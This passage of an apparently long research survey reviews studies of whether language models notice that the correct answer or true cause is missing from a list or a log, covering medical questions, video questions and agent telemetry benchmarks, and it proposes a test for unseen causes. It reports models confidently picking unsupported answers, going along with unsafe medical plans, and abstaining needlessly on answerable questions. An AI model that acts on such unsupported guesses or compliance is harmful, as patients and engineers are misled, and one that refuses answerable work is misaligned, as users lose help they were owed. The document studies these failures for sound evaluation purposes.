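| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 1.4% | 60.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 74.6% | 1.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 74.8% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 5.8% |

The figures near zero are weak evidence of what the models believed, because the prompt demanded a letter. People who have to tick one of three boxes usually tick one too. The last two columns are more informative, and they show that even the best of these models accepted about four in ten lists that lacked the correct answer.

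These are older models, but later ones still vary widely. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that eleven models whose instructions allowed them to answer "none" picked a wrong option in 12% to 97.5% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every benchmark, but the share of unanswerable questions it answered ranged from 17% on one benchmark to 54% on a medical one.

A model can hardly notice that an answer is missing if it never knew the answer. Wang and colleagues found that the odds of choosing "none of the above" were about three to five times higher on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, though even then models usually chose one of the wrong options. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tested each model only on questions it solved reliably. Models were told that there might be no valid option and that choosing an invalid one carried a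 penalty. GPT-5 still chose an invalid option in 10.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano in 45.5%, so ignorance explains only some of the failures.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helps. On another set of questions, Qwen3-VL chose "none of the above" in 48% of cases instead of 17% when Wang and colleagues told it to check each option against the video before answering. Its answers grew from about 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 1,000, and its accuracy fell by three points on questions that still included the correct answer.

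Models that received more frames from a video answered more of the original questions correctly but rejected fewer of the lists that lacked the correct answer. To check whether longer input alone caused this, the researchers repeated a single frame for one model, which had almost no effect. They suggest that extra detail gives the model more to match with the remaining wrong answers. A longer log might likewise give a model more to match with wrong explanations for a suspicious edit, though nobody in these studies tested that.

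### Premature closure in medical models

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, looked for this error in five models between November 2025 and April 2026.

The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on material from African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set and shuffled these with the intact ones. The prompt didn't say that some questions had no correct option, but it told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate and gave them a way to do so. The researchers call it a false action when a model picks an option on a question that has no correct one, so the rate of false actions is the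 same measure as the unsupported-answer rate.

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

With the ordinary prompt, false-action rates ranged from 55% to 81% on MedQA and from 53% to 82% on AfriMed-QA. The safety prompt added a rule that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and included the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." With this prompt, the average rate fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets.

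Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions, less than one would expect if the prompt had merely made them more reluctant to answer anything. These models seem to have had some information that distinguished lists missing the correct answer from intact ones, but they didn't use it until the prompt raised the standard for answering.

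The study also tested the models on 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Another language model judged whether each answer was premature. On average, the models answered prematurely 30% of the time, ranging from 21% for GPT-5.4 to 45% for DeepSeek R1. That average includes 250 questions that gave enough information for a direct answer and so could not be answered prematurely. Among the other 611, the rate works out to about 42%.

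On average, the models answered prematurely 81% of the time when a question lacked necessary details but contained no sign of danger, and 19% of the time when details were missing and the situation might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that the models react to explicit signs of risk better than to missing information. But the two kinds of question also had different scoring rules. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without asking for clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without sending the patient to suitable care. A model could therefore pass an urgent question by recommending a hospital without recognising that anything was missing.

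In one of the low-risk cases, a patient described recurring hand tremors, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending follow-up care. The researchers present this as premature closure. The response may be poor medical advice, but it lists several possible causes without committing to one. The open-ended results are therefore weaker evidence about how models handle unseen causes than the multiple-choice results are.

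This applies even more to the last part of the study, which used 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The models gave inappropriate guidance in 78% of cases on average. In one example, a five-year-old has clear signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. The question contains enough information to identify the likely cause, and the error is going along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on these questions, at 59%, but the highest on both multiple-choice sets, so a tester shouldn't expect one of these measures to predict another.

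The safety prompt lowered the rates by 4 to 8 points on the HealthBench questions and by 9 to 20 points on the provocative ones, but every model still failed on more than half of the provocative questions. GPT-5.4, one of the five models tested, was the judge for the main results on both kinds of question. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the answers, and the two judges agreed fairly well.

### The leftover options matter

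The wrong options in medical questions are usually plausible, since exam writers choose them to tempt students. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, October 2026) shows how much this matters. Munot tested three decision models, Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. A decision model returns a probability for each option on a list and writes no text. Munot gave the models lists in which "none of the above" was the only correct choice and counted how often they selected it.

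When the other options came at random from elsewhere in the same dataset, the models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. One of the datasets, HotpotQA, asks which passages support the answer to a question and supplies its own wrong passages, often on related subjects. With those passages as the options, the rate was 79% to 88%. In the third test, the models read the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and had to say which articles had been violated. In the 153 cases with no violation, Jev chose "none of the above" 37% of the time, GPT-6 Luna Decisions 17% and Liquid d1 7%.

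So the models had no general difficulty rejecting a list, but they failed when one of the choices looked right. Unlike the other cases, the legal cases had no correct answer for Munot to delete, because the court had found no violation. These cases exist because somebody believed that the state had violated an article, so the facts often make that conclusion tempting, and informed people may disagree about some of them. An agent is in a similar position when it reads a log in which an edit comes just before a failure.

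Wang and colleagues found something similar with video. Their models were worse at rejecting lists with no correct answer when the questions were about the order and timing of events. In those questions, the remaining choices were closer in meaning to the deleted answer.

### What happens to confidence

A model that recognises that the true answer is missing should become much less confident in whatever it picks. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested this on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Across 28 models, average accuracy fell from 74% to 35%.

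For one of them, GPT-4o mini, they also measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 49%, while its confidence fell by an average of 3 percentage points. The model reasoned step by step in the accuracy test and answered immediately in the confidence test, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A programmer relying on the confidence figure would have had almost no warning that the correct answer was no longer among the ordinary options.

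Mathematics was a partial exception, with accuracy falling by 18% in college mathematics compared with 66% in business ethics. The researchers suggest that a model can solve a mathematical problem first and then find that its answer isn't listed, whereas in ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. Diagnostic questions can be of either kind. Dim headlights suggest a flat battery before anyone reads the options, but when a log shows only an edit and a failure, there is little to do except compare the candidates.

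Wang and colleagues compared confidence before and after deletion in six video models and found that the two distributions largely overlapped. They also found that the probability of "none of the above" was close to zero in most cases, while the wrong option that the model chose received a high probability.

Confidence is harder to interpret when a model can't reject every option. Munot's models had to divide a total probability of one among the options, whether or not any was correct. On lists of randomly chosen software tools, none of which suited the request, their average confidence in the top choice was 0.74 to 0.79. When "none of the above" was added to lists of the same kind, they selected it in 93% to 98% of their answers. As in van Fraassen's point about comparing hypotheses, the high confidence evidently meant only that one tool seemed better than the others, not that it was any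 good.

GPT-6 Luna Decisions could also refuse to return any probabilities, and it did so for 46% of the lists of random options and 4% of most others. When Munot resent one of the refused requests with "none of the above" or a suitable passage added, the model answered it. Some of the refusals were probably abstentions, so a tester who discarded them as technical failures would underestimate how often the model detected a bad list.

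### What can spoil the test

Removing the correct answer from a question sometimes makes another option a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues give the example of an exam question that asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" becomes reasonable because it is the stage just before. They therefore left out questions whose options form a sequence, along with those that have no single exact answer. They used a language model to sort the questions, and it agreed with human judges 72% of the time on a sample of 200, so some unsuitable questions probably remained.

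"Which of the following is the most likely cause?" has a correct answer even when the list omits the true cause, because one of the listed causes is still more likely than the others. A model that picks worn spark plugs may therefore only be answering the question as worded. It is safer to ask what caused the failure and to say that the list may not contain the cause.

The phrase "none of the above" can also affect the result. In tests by Tam and colleagues, a small Llama model got 32% right with "none of the above" and only 13% with "answer not found". People also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. In an experiment with students that the same researchers cite, the average score fell from 61% to 42%. Qwen3-VL chose the phrase between 18% and 30% of the time, depending on where Wang and colleagues put it among the options. A careful tester would vary both the wording and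 the position, and include some lists of obviously wrong options. If the model chooses "none of the above" for those lists, aversion to the phrase can't be the main reason for its failures elsewhere.

Training can make a model choose "none of the above" more often without making it much better at judging whether a list contains the correct answer. Tam and colleagues trained another Llama model on examples in which the phrase was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when the phrase was the right answer, and fell from 64% to 55% when it was a wrong one. Before training, the model had tended to avoid the phrase, which artificially raised its accuracy on questions where the phrase was wrong.

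A habit of abstaining is just as misleading. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer present and then with another wrong option in its place. With the answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the answer raised the abstention rate by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and for six of the eight models the rise was too small to rule out chance. A test using only questions without a correct answer would have made ChatGPT Astra look far better than ChatGPT 5.6 Terra at noticing that the answer was missing, when it mostly abstained either way. Handler and colleagues kept half of their questions intact so that they could detect this habit from the rate of needless abstention.

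Finally, few of these questions are about causes. MMLU covers everything from law to algebra, Munot's lists contain passages, tools and legal articles, and MedQA mixes diagnosis with treatment decisions. To test a debugging agent, a tester should start with failures that engineers have already explained, list the plausible causes, and delete the true one from both the options and the log. Otherwise the agent can simply read the cause in the log. But after the deletion, the log may fit one of the remaining causes as well as it fits the deleted one. "None of the above" is then no longer the only defensible answer, and the tester needs the model's probabilities instead of its choice.

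## Tests in which two different causes leave the same record

When a tester deletes the true cause from a log, a model may still be able to work it out from what remains, in which case it is right to name it. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) met this problem in *Load-Bearing Context*, which used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver uses them to translate new sentences. They made two altered versions of each puzzle, one missing a random example and the other missing the example whose loss should spoil the most questions. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, they removed the only sentence containing *hoti* ("is"), a word needed for two questions.

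Majmudar and Filatova told three models to write "N/A" when the examples were insufficient, but the models rarely did. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as well on an altered version it had labeled unsolvable as on the original. This is partly because many of the questions didn't depend on the deleted example. A missing word can also share parts with words in other examples, and a model may have memorized a published puzzle during training. They therefore don't claim that the altered puzzles are strictly unsolvable.

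Choosing incomplete evidence more carefully reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, had people check 250 scientific claims, each paired with related text that was labelled as not settling the claim. In 10.8% of cases the checkers disagreed with the label, for example because the text did support the claim. A test that used these cases would penalise a model for reading the evidence correctly.

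### Why identical records settle the matter

In a matched pair, the tester produces two runs with different causes but gives the model the same text for both, down to the last byte. Suppose the coding agent's edit breaks the test in one run and another process breaks it in the other. Because the logs are identical, the model blames the edit with the same probability q in both runs. It is right with probability q in the first run and at most 1 − q in the second, so its average accuracy over the pair cannot exceed one half, however much it knows or however well it reasons.

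Engineers have applied the same argument to machines. In *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, Cassez (2010) treats a fault as an event that an observer cannot see and must infer from visible events. Diagnosis is impossible if, however long the observer waits after the fault, some faulty run still produces the same visible sequence as some fault-free run.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes this problem for language-model agents. If two situations are identical in everything an agent is allowed to read, the agent is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question. Adding the same line to both prompts changes that probability equally. Better instructions can therefore make the agent more willing to abstain in both situations, but they can't help it tell them apart.

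### How TelemetrySuffBench creates its faults

Zhu and Pu built TelemetrySuffBench, published in August 2026, around pairs of different causes that leave the same record. Telemetry is the record software produces as it runs. In each simulated run, an agent system must update one item, such as a support ticket, and then check the result. The system has nine kinds of component, including planning, memory and retrieval. The components pass along a label for the item, and a registry lists which item each label refers to.

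To create a fault, the generator makes one component choose a valid label that belongs to a different ticket. Nothing goes wrong until several steps later, when the system looks up the label and gets the wrong ticket. A tool that is working correctly then updates that ticket, and a final check finds the mismatch. The origin is the choice of label, and the symptom is the update to the wrong ticket.

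Of the benchmark's 312 traces, 96 have no fault and the other 216 form 108 pairs. The two runs in a pair share the task, the symptom and the outcome, but the wrong label enters at a different component in each. Five models had to decide whether a fault had occurred and, if so, use lists of candidates to pick the component and the event where it began.

### Detecting a failure without locating its origin

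Zhu and Pu showed the models six views of each trace. Two follow OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, standards for recording what software and AI applications do. Both standards keep the same fields for these traces, so the table combines the two views. F1 measures detection by combining the share of faults a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| View | What remains | Detection F1 | Correct origin event |
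|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the hidden answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Event types, statuses, links between events, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry and OpenInference | The fields these standards cover | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Content redacted | The events and their links, with their contents blanked out | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
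| Structural | Event numbers, types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

Labelling every run faulty would give an F1 of about 82%, so the lowest figures in the last two rows reflect little or no real detection. In the metadata and standards views, however, the models detected almost every failure but located almost none of the origins.

In those views, between 97.9% and 99.0% of answers for faulty runs wrongly named the symptom as the cause. A programmer who followed these answers would have taken apart the update tool. In the structural view, 48% of answers were abstentions, 39% named the final check and 13% were malformed.

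Zhu and Pu divided the record into seven kinds of information and removed one kind at a time to find out which details matter. They used 144 faulty runs. With the full record, the models located between 40% and 100% of the origins.

| Kind of information | Examples | Correct origin event without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision content | The label that a component chose | 0% |
| Registry and sources | Which ticket each label means | 9.0–66.0% |
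| Identity | Which component acted, and in what kind of event | 5.6–61.8% (in a smaller record) |
| Links | Which event led to which | 56.2–100% |
| Tool inputs and states | Arguments, results, memory operations | 81.2–100% |
| Checking evidence | Expected and actual target | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status | Success or failure, error text | 41.0–100% |

The smaller record in the identity row contained only decisions, the registry and the checking evidence. Adding identity to it raised accuracy to 86–100%, because a diagnostician can do little with a wrong label without knowing which component chose it. Four of the five models did at least as well without tool inputs and states as with them, so extra detail about later steps may have caused some answers to miss the origin.

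Removing the decision content makes the two runs in every pair identical, so no model could have located the origins reliably. The models were never right, though random guesses among the events would sometimes have been. In 98% of cases they chose the event where the system looked up the label, which was the wrong answer for both runs.

Results were similar for a second kind of fault, in which a component had accepted conflicting evidence. Of 25 such runs, GPT-5.6 Sol located the origin in 23 with the full record and in none without the decision content. In 218 natural agent failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the five models located between 10% and 24% of the origins with the full record and none with its contents blanked out.

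### Abstention when the record fits two origins

For the abstention test, Zhu and Pu prepared four versions of each of 72 pairs of runs. Two versions contained enough information to identify the origin, and the other two left it undetermined. Of the undetermined versions, one was sparse and the other included as much information as possible while remaining identical for both runs, which in practice meant omitting only the decision content. Zhu and Pu required the whole input to match, including the instructions and the lists of candidates.

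The plain instruction told the models to abstain when the evidence didn't identify one origin. Another instruction told them to eliminate rival origins before answering. The table gives results for rich records.

| Model | Unsupported answers, plain | Unsupported answers, eliminating rivals | Needless abstentions, plain | Needless abstentions, eliminating rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
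| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both runs in a pair have the same text, so each unsupported-answer rate is based on 72 different inputs. Claude Opus 5's rate of 12.5% represents nine of those inputs. The improvements are still too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of 35 to 63 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 6 to 21 for Claude Opus 5.

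To see whether an instruction did more than make a model reluctant to answer, one can compare how often the model names a cause when the record supports one and when it doesn't. Excluding malformed replies, GPT-5.5 named a cause in about 96% of answerable cases and 88% of undetermined ones under the plain instruction, a gap of 9 points. When the instruction required it to rule out rival causes, the gap grew to more than 50 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap grew from about 31 points to 52, although it abstained on a third of the answerable records. Both models became better at telling the two kinds of record apart, which Claude Opus 5 already did well.

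DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max had no gap. Two further wordings of the instruction didn't help. Across all four versions of the records, their combined rate of correct origins and correct abstentions fell from about 38% to 26% when they had to eliminate rivals. Abstaining on the sparse records alone would score 25%.

Even with this instruction, the remaining unsupported answers mostly named later events, such as the symptom, so few would have been right by luck. On a fresh set of 72 pairs, the instruction reduced unsupported answers for four models and made no difference for Qwen 3.7 Max. The four included DeepSeek-V4-Pro this time, so its earlier 100% is not a fixed property of the model.

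### Rich and sparse records

No model gave an unsupported answer on a sparse record under any of the four instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max could evidently follow an instruction to abstain, but they did so only when the record was visibly sparse. When the record was detailed, they always named something in it as the cause, even though a detailed record can leave the cause just as undetermined as a sparse one.

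Qiu and colleagues produced a similar split through training. They trained a small model to check claims, using the same "no evidence" marker for every example with insufficient evidence. The model recognised the marker perfectly, but it missed all 54 cases in which the text was related to the claim yet insufficient. It labelled the claim as supported in most of those cases. A tester who uses only sparse records would learn little about how a model handles detailed logs in which an innocent edit looks suspicious.

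In the rich records, Zhu and Pu replaced hidden fields with a visible marker, and they acknowledge that the answerable and undetermined records differ in more than answerability. A model might have learned to abstain whenever the decision fields contained the marker, without considering rival origins. The prompt that asked for elimination may only have drawn attention to the markers.

Xu and Guan (2026), in *SILICA*, ask two questions about the same evidence, so a model can't tell which one is answerable from how the evidence looks. Their prompts describe 128 possible versions of an invented language, and three dictionary entries narrow these to 16. One question has the same answer in all 16 versions. The other has one answer in eight and a different answer in the rest, so the model should abstain. Xu and Guan had dropped an early design after finding that a simple rule could sort its questions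 with 93% accuracy without using the values in the evidence.

On the final version of the test, four Qwen2.5 models that had to answer without written reasoning named an answer about equally often on both kinds of question. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, had a gap of 43 points between the two kinds when it could reason at length and no gap when it couldn't. Reasoning at length wasn't enough by itself, since a small Qwen3 model wrote thousands of tokens per question and had a gap of only 3 points.

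A model also needs to get both members of a pair right. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, asked six open models either to answer a physics question or to request another measurement. The right decision differed between the two images in each pair, but models that replied directly made the same decision for both in at least 95% of pairs. Only the paired score exposes this failure, because a model that always answered without requesting a measurement would have been right on half the images.

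### Newer models on related tasks

Later models have done well on some tests of insufficient evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes 12 questions about satellite images that the available evidence can't settle. In 36 runs on these questions, GPT-6 Astra abstained every time, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times and Gemini 3 Flash 5 times. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 39% of runs on recognition questions that had an answer, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

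*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested models on files from accident and defect investigations. The researchers removed the evidence a conclusion depended on and, in comparison files, removed the same number of other items. GPT-6 Sol declared the case closed 83% of the time when that evidence remained and 35% when it was gone. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 100% and 93% of the time. The test had only 23 cases, and GPT-6 Sol had an advantage because the researchers used its citations to decide which items the conclusion depended on. Some of the reduced files may also have contained enough other evidence to support the conclusion, a problem that matched records avoid.

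Models also still make the opposite error. In *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which pairs safe tasks with unsafe counterparts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly abstained on 31% of the safe tasks even when it could retrieve the missing evidence. None of these tests involves two causes with the same record, so they don't show how the newer models would handle Zhu and Pu's rich records.

### A variant for causes outside the record

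The faults in Zhu and Pu's TelemetrySuffBench are synthetic, and most come from a single mechanism. A more serious limit for a study of outside causes is that the true origin is always an event in the trace and on the list of candidates. Even when the label that planning chose is hidden, the planning event remains visible. The benchmark therefore tests records that leave the origin undetermined, but a model could do well on it without allowing for a cause that the log omits. It also accepts only a named origin or an abstention, so a model that puts 55% on planning and 45% on memory has to give the same reply as one that has no idea.

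A proposed change to the benchmark could test outside causes directly. It adds a background process that can replace the label after the recorded components have handled it and before the system looks it up. Like the process that changed the coding agent's database, this one produces no events in the trace.

The generator then creates three runs of each task. Planning chooses the wrong label in the first, memory supplies it in the second, and the background process makes the switch in the third while every recorded component works correctly. The model receives the trace without any labels, so all three runs have the same text. The tester should leave the label fields out entirely, because a marker for hidden text would reveal that something is missing. The prompt also must not mention the background process, because that would make it a visible cause. The list of answers contains the recorded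 components and "not in this record", and the model assigns each a probability.

The model also needs a basis for those probabilities, so the prompt can summarise 100 resolved failures, of which 40 began in planning, 30 in memory and 30 with an outside cause that left no event in the record. The right answer will vary between failures if, for example, looking up the label takes unusually long in 60% of those with an outside cause and in 20% of the others.

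| Lookup | Planning | Memory | Not in this record | Correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 failures | 6 failures | 18 failures | 25%, 19%, 56% |
| Normal | 32 failures | 24 failures | 12 failures | 47%, 35%, 18% |

The probability assigned to "not in this record" should rise from 18% to 56% when the lookup is slow. A model that always picks a visible event as the cause would assign it 0% in both rows, and one that tends to favor unseen causes would assign it the same high probability in both. Because the three runs share one text, the tester can send that text once and compare the reply with these percentages, using a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

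Questions with known correct probabilities already exist. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models past cases with known outcomes and then a new case, and the correct probability follows from the description. *Latent Coherence* (2026) includes a diagnosis problem that lists three possible faults in a machine and states that exactly one is present. The proposed test would leave out that statement.

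Three kinds of control record would help to interpret the results:

| What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Planning choosing the wrong label | Planning, close to 100% |
| Every component handling the right label, and an update to the wrong ticket | "Not in this record", close to 100% |
| No labels, and a statement that only planning and memory can alter them | Planning 57%, memory 43%, "not in this record" 0% |

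The first control identifies models that treat an unseen cause as likely even when the log shows the fault. In the second, a model can infer an outside cause by elimination, so failure would suggest that it misinterprets the option of naming an outside cause or avoids choosing it. The third has the same gap in the record as the main test but rules out an outside cause, so a model that treats every undetermined record as a sign of an unseen cause would fail it.

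Following Xu and Guan, the tester could also ask which ticket the system changed. The answer is in the same trace, so a model that reacts only to how the record looks would abstain on this question too.

The tester chooses how often the background process interferes, so a good result would show that a model can use stated frequencies when a cause is invisible, but not that it can estimate how often real logs omit the cause. The tester could measure the model's default estimate by removing the 100 resolved failures from the prompt, but then no single probability would be correct for the artificial system, and the tester would need frequencies from real failures to judge the answer.

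## Getting the model's probability for unmentioned causes

The test proposed above depends on the probability that a model assigns to "not in this record". A tester can get this number in four ways without using signals inside the network: ask the model for it, read it from the probabilities the model computes for its next word, count how often the model names an outside cause when it answers freely, or work it out from the model's answers to other questions. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same model and log.

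### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to list the visible causes, add an entry such as "something this log does not mention", and ask the model for a probability for each. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) contains a similar prompt for mathematical problems, but there the model writes the list itself. It must propose fewer than five answers, include "None of the above", and make the probabilities sum to one. If this format is used for causes and the model lists "another process changed the database", the tester has to count that entry towards the outside probability along with "None of the above".

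This method measures the model's answer after the entry has raised the possibility of an unmentioned cause. A model that gives the entry 30% might never have accounted for such a cause unprompted.

Stated numbers are also coarse. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), models rated their confidence in answers to exam questions from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 used only 23 different values, and three of them made up 83% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 18, and its three most common made up 92%. Rounding 29% to 30% does little harm, but a model whose smallest answer above zero is 5% must either overstate a 1% chance fivefold or rule it out.

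A tester who can see the probabilities of individual digits can average over them to get a finer-grained estimate. If the model would write "30%" with probability 0.6 and "25%" with probability 0.4, the average is 28%. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a shortcut that averages each digit separately, and notes that the digits are not independent. In this example the shortcut gives 26%, because the first digit averages 2.6 and the second is almost certainly 0 once the model has written "3".

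Another remedy is to ask the model for several estimates. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single estimate with five weighted ones in 15 model set-ups. The models judged everyday inferences before and after receiving a new piece of information. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. This matters for outside causes because a model that starts at exactly zero can't respond to later evidence. In most set-ups, however, the averaged answers also changed less after the new information.

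A model can give different numbers when a tester repeats the same question. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that repeated judgments varied most in the middle of the scale, so a single answer of 50% is less reliable than a single answer of 2%. If the model answers in words, the tester also has to learn what probabilities those words stand for. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which a model turns a number into a phrase such as "unlikely" and then back into a number, which should be close to the original.

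### Reading token probabilities

A model computes a probability for each possible next token before it writes one. The tester can label the causes with letters, ask for one letter, and read off the probability of the letter for an outside cause. This avoids the rounding in probabilities the model states. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found that such readings depended less on the language of the question than stated confidence did.

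The reading is the probability that the model answers with that letter before it has written out any reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that, on video questions, this probability can be close to zero even when "none of the above" is the right answer.

Many commercial services return only the 20 most likely tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes a workaround that divides the leftover probability, up to a cap, among the answer letters missing from that list. If the letter for an outside cause is missing, its figure comes from this rule, and a reader can infer only that the model's own probability was small.

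Wording affects token probabilities and stated probabilities differently. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not apply, so the two probabilities should sum to one. Token probabilities summed to 0.74 on average and favoured "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. Stated probabilities summed to 1.05 on average and favoured "yes" on both in 47 pairs.

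Suppose a model with this weakness gives "yes" a probability of 20% when asked whether the cause lay outside the log, and 50% when asked whether it lay inside. The first answer puts the probability of an outside cause at 20%, while the second implies 50%. A tester should ask both questions and report the gap. Some models may have almost no gap, since *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5 almost always gave an event and its opposite probabilities that summed to one.

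### Counting free answers

The tester can instead ask "Why did the test fail?" 200 times without offering any causes, and count the answers that include a cause not in the log. Because the question doesn't hint at such a cause, the count measures how often the model gives one unprompted.

How often a model gives an answer can differ greatly from the probability it would state for that answer. If a model assigns the edit a 70% probability and always names its most likely candidate, it will name the edit all 200 times. Counting answers would then put the probability of an outside cause at zero, although the model would have stated 30% if asked for a probability.

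*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Models simulated survey respondents in panels of up to 500. When each simulated respondent chose from the options, 66 of 128 options received no votes. Two of five models produced no respondents who had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. When the models gave probabilities instead, every option received some probability. The paper notes that this happens almost automatically, and that on one set of questions the probabilities were further from the human answers than the counts were. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model rules out unseen causes, but a probability above zero isn't necessarily accurate.

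A tester can also use the Good-Turing estimate, applied earlier to past incidents, to decide when to stop sampling. If six of the 200 answers name a cause that no other answer names, about 3% of further answers should bring a new cause. This estimate covers only causes the model would name with more sampling. Paraphrases inflate it, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes, because "a parallel job overwrote the table" and "another process changed the data" count as two causes unless someone merges them.

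### How the list changes the answer

When a tester adds causes to a list, "something else" no longer covers them, so its probability should fall by exactly their combined probability. People don't answer this way. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with pain in the lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", and the other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses.

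| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| "None of the above", plus the three added diagnoses where shown | 50% | 69% |

The researchers had told all the doctors that the patient had a single condition and that their numbers should add up to 100%, so checking the total would not have revealed the problem.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities. Naming the possibilities inside a broad category usually makes the category seem more likely, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and draws attention to ones they had already considered. The theory also predicts that separate probability judgments of two complementary outcomes will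 sum to about 100%, and that judgments of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility will sum to over 100%.

Redelmeier and colleagues found both patterns. Four groups of physicians each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for the same heart attack patient, and the average answers summed to 164%. When medical students judged only whether he would survive or die in hospital, the averages summed to 99%.

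One objection is that naming a possibility also hints that it is likely, since people seldom mention a diagnosis without a reason. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that the effect was strong in the heart attack study even though the physicians knew that others were judging different outcomes. A language model may likewise assign a higher probability to a cause simply because the tester listed it. The tester can reduce this effect by telling the model that the same list accompanies every failure.

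Models don't simply copy the human pattern. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested decision models on multiple-choice questions about images. When the researchers merged two options into "A or B", the smallest model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than it had given the two separate options combined. In one case, it gave "upper left" 98% and "upper left or bottom right" 31%. The largest model's shortfall was 5.4 points. If an entry for all unlisted causes behaves the same way, it will receive too little probability, but the study merged only options that the models had already seen by name.

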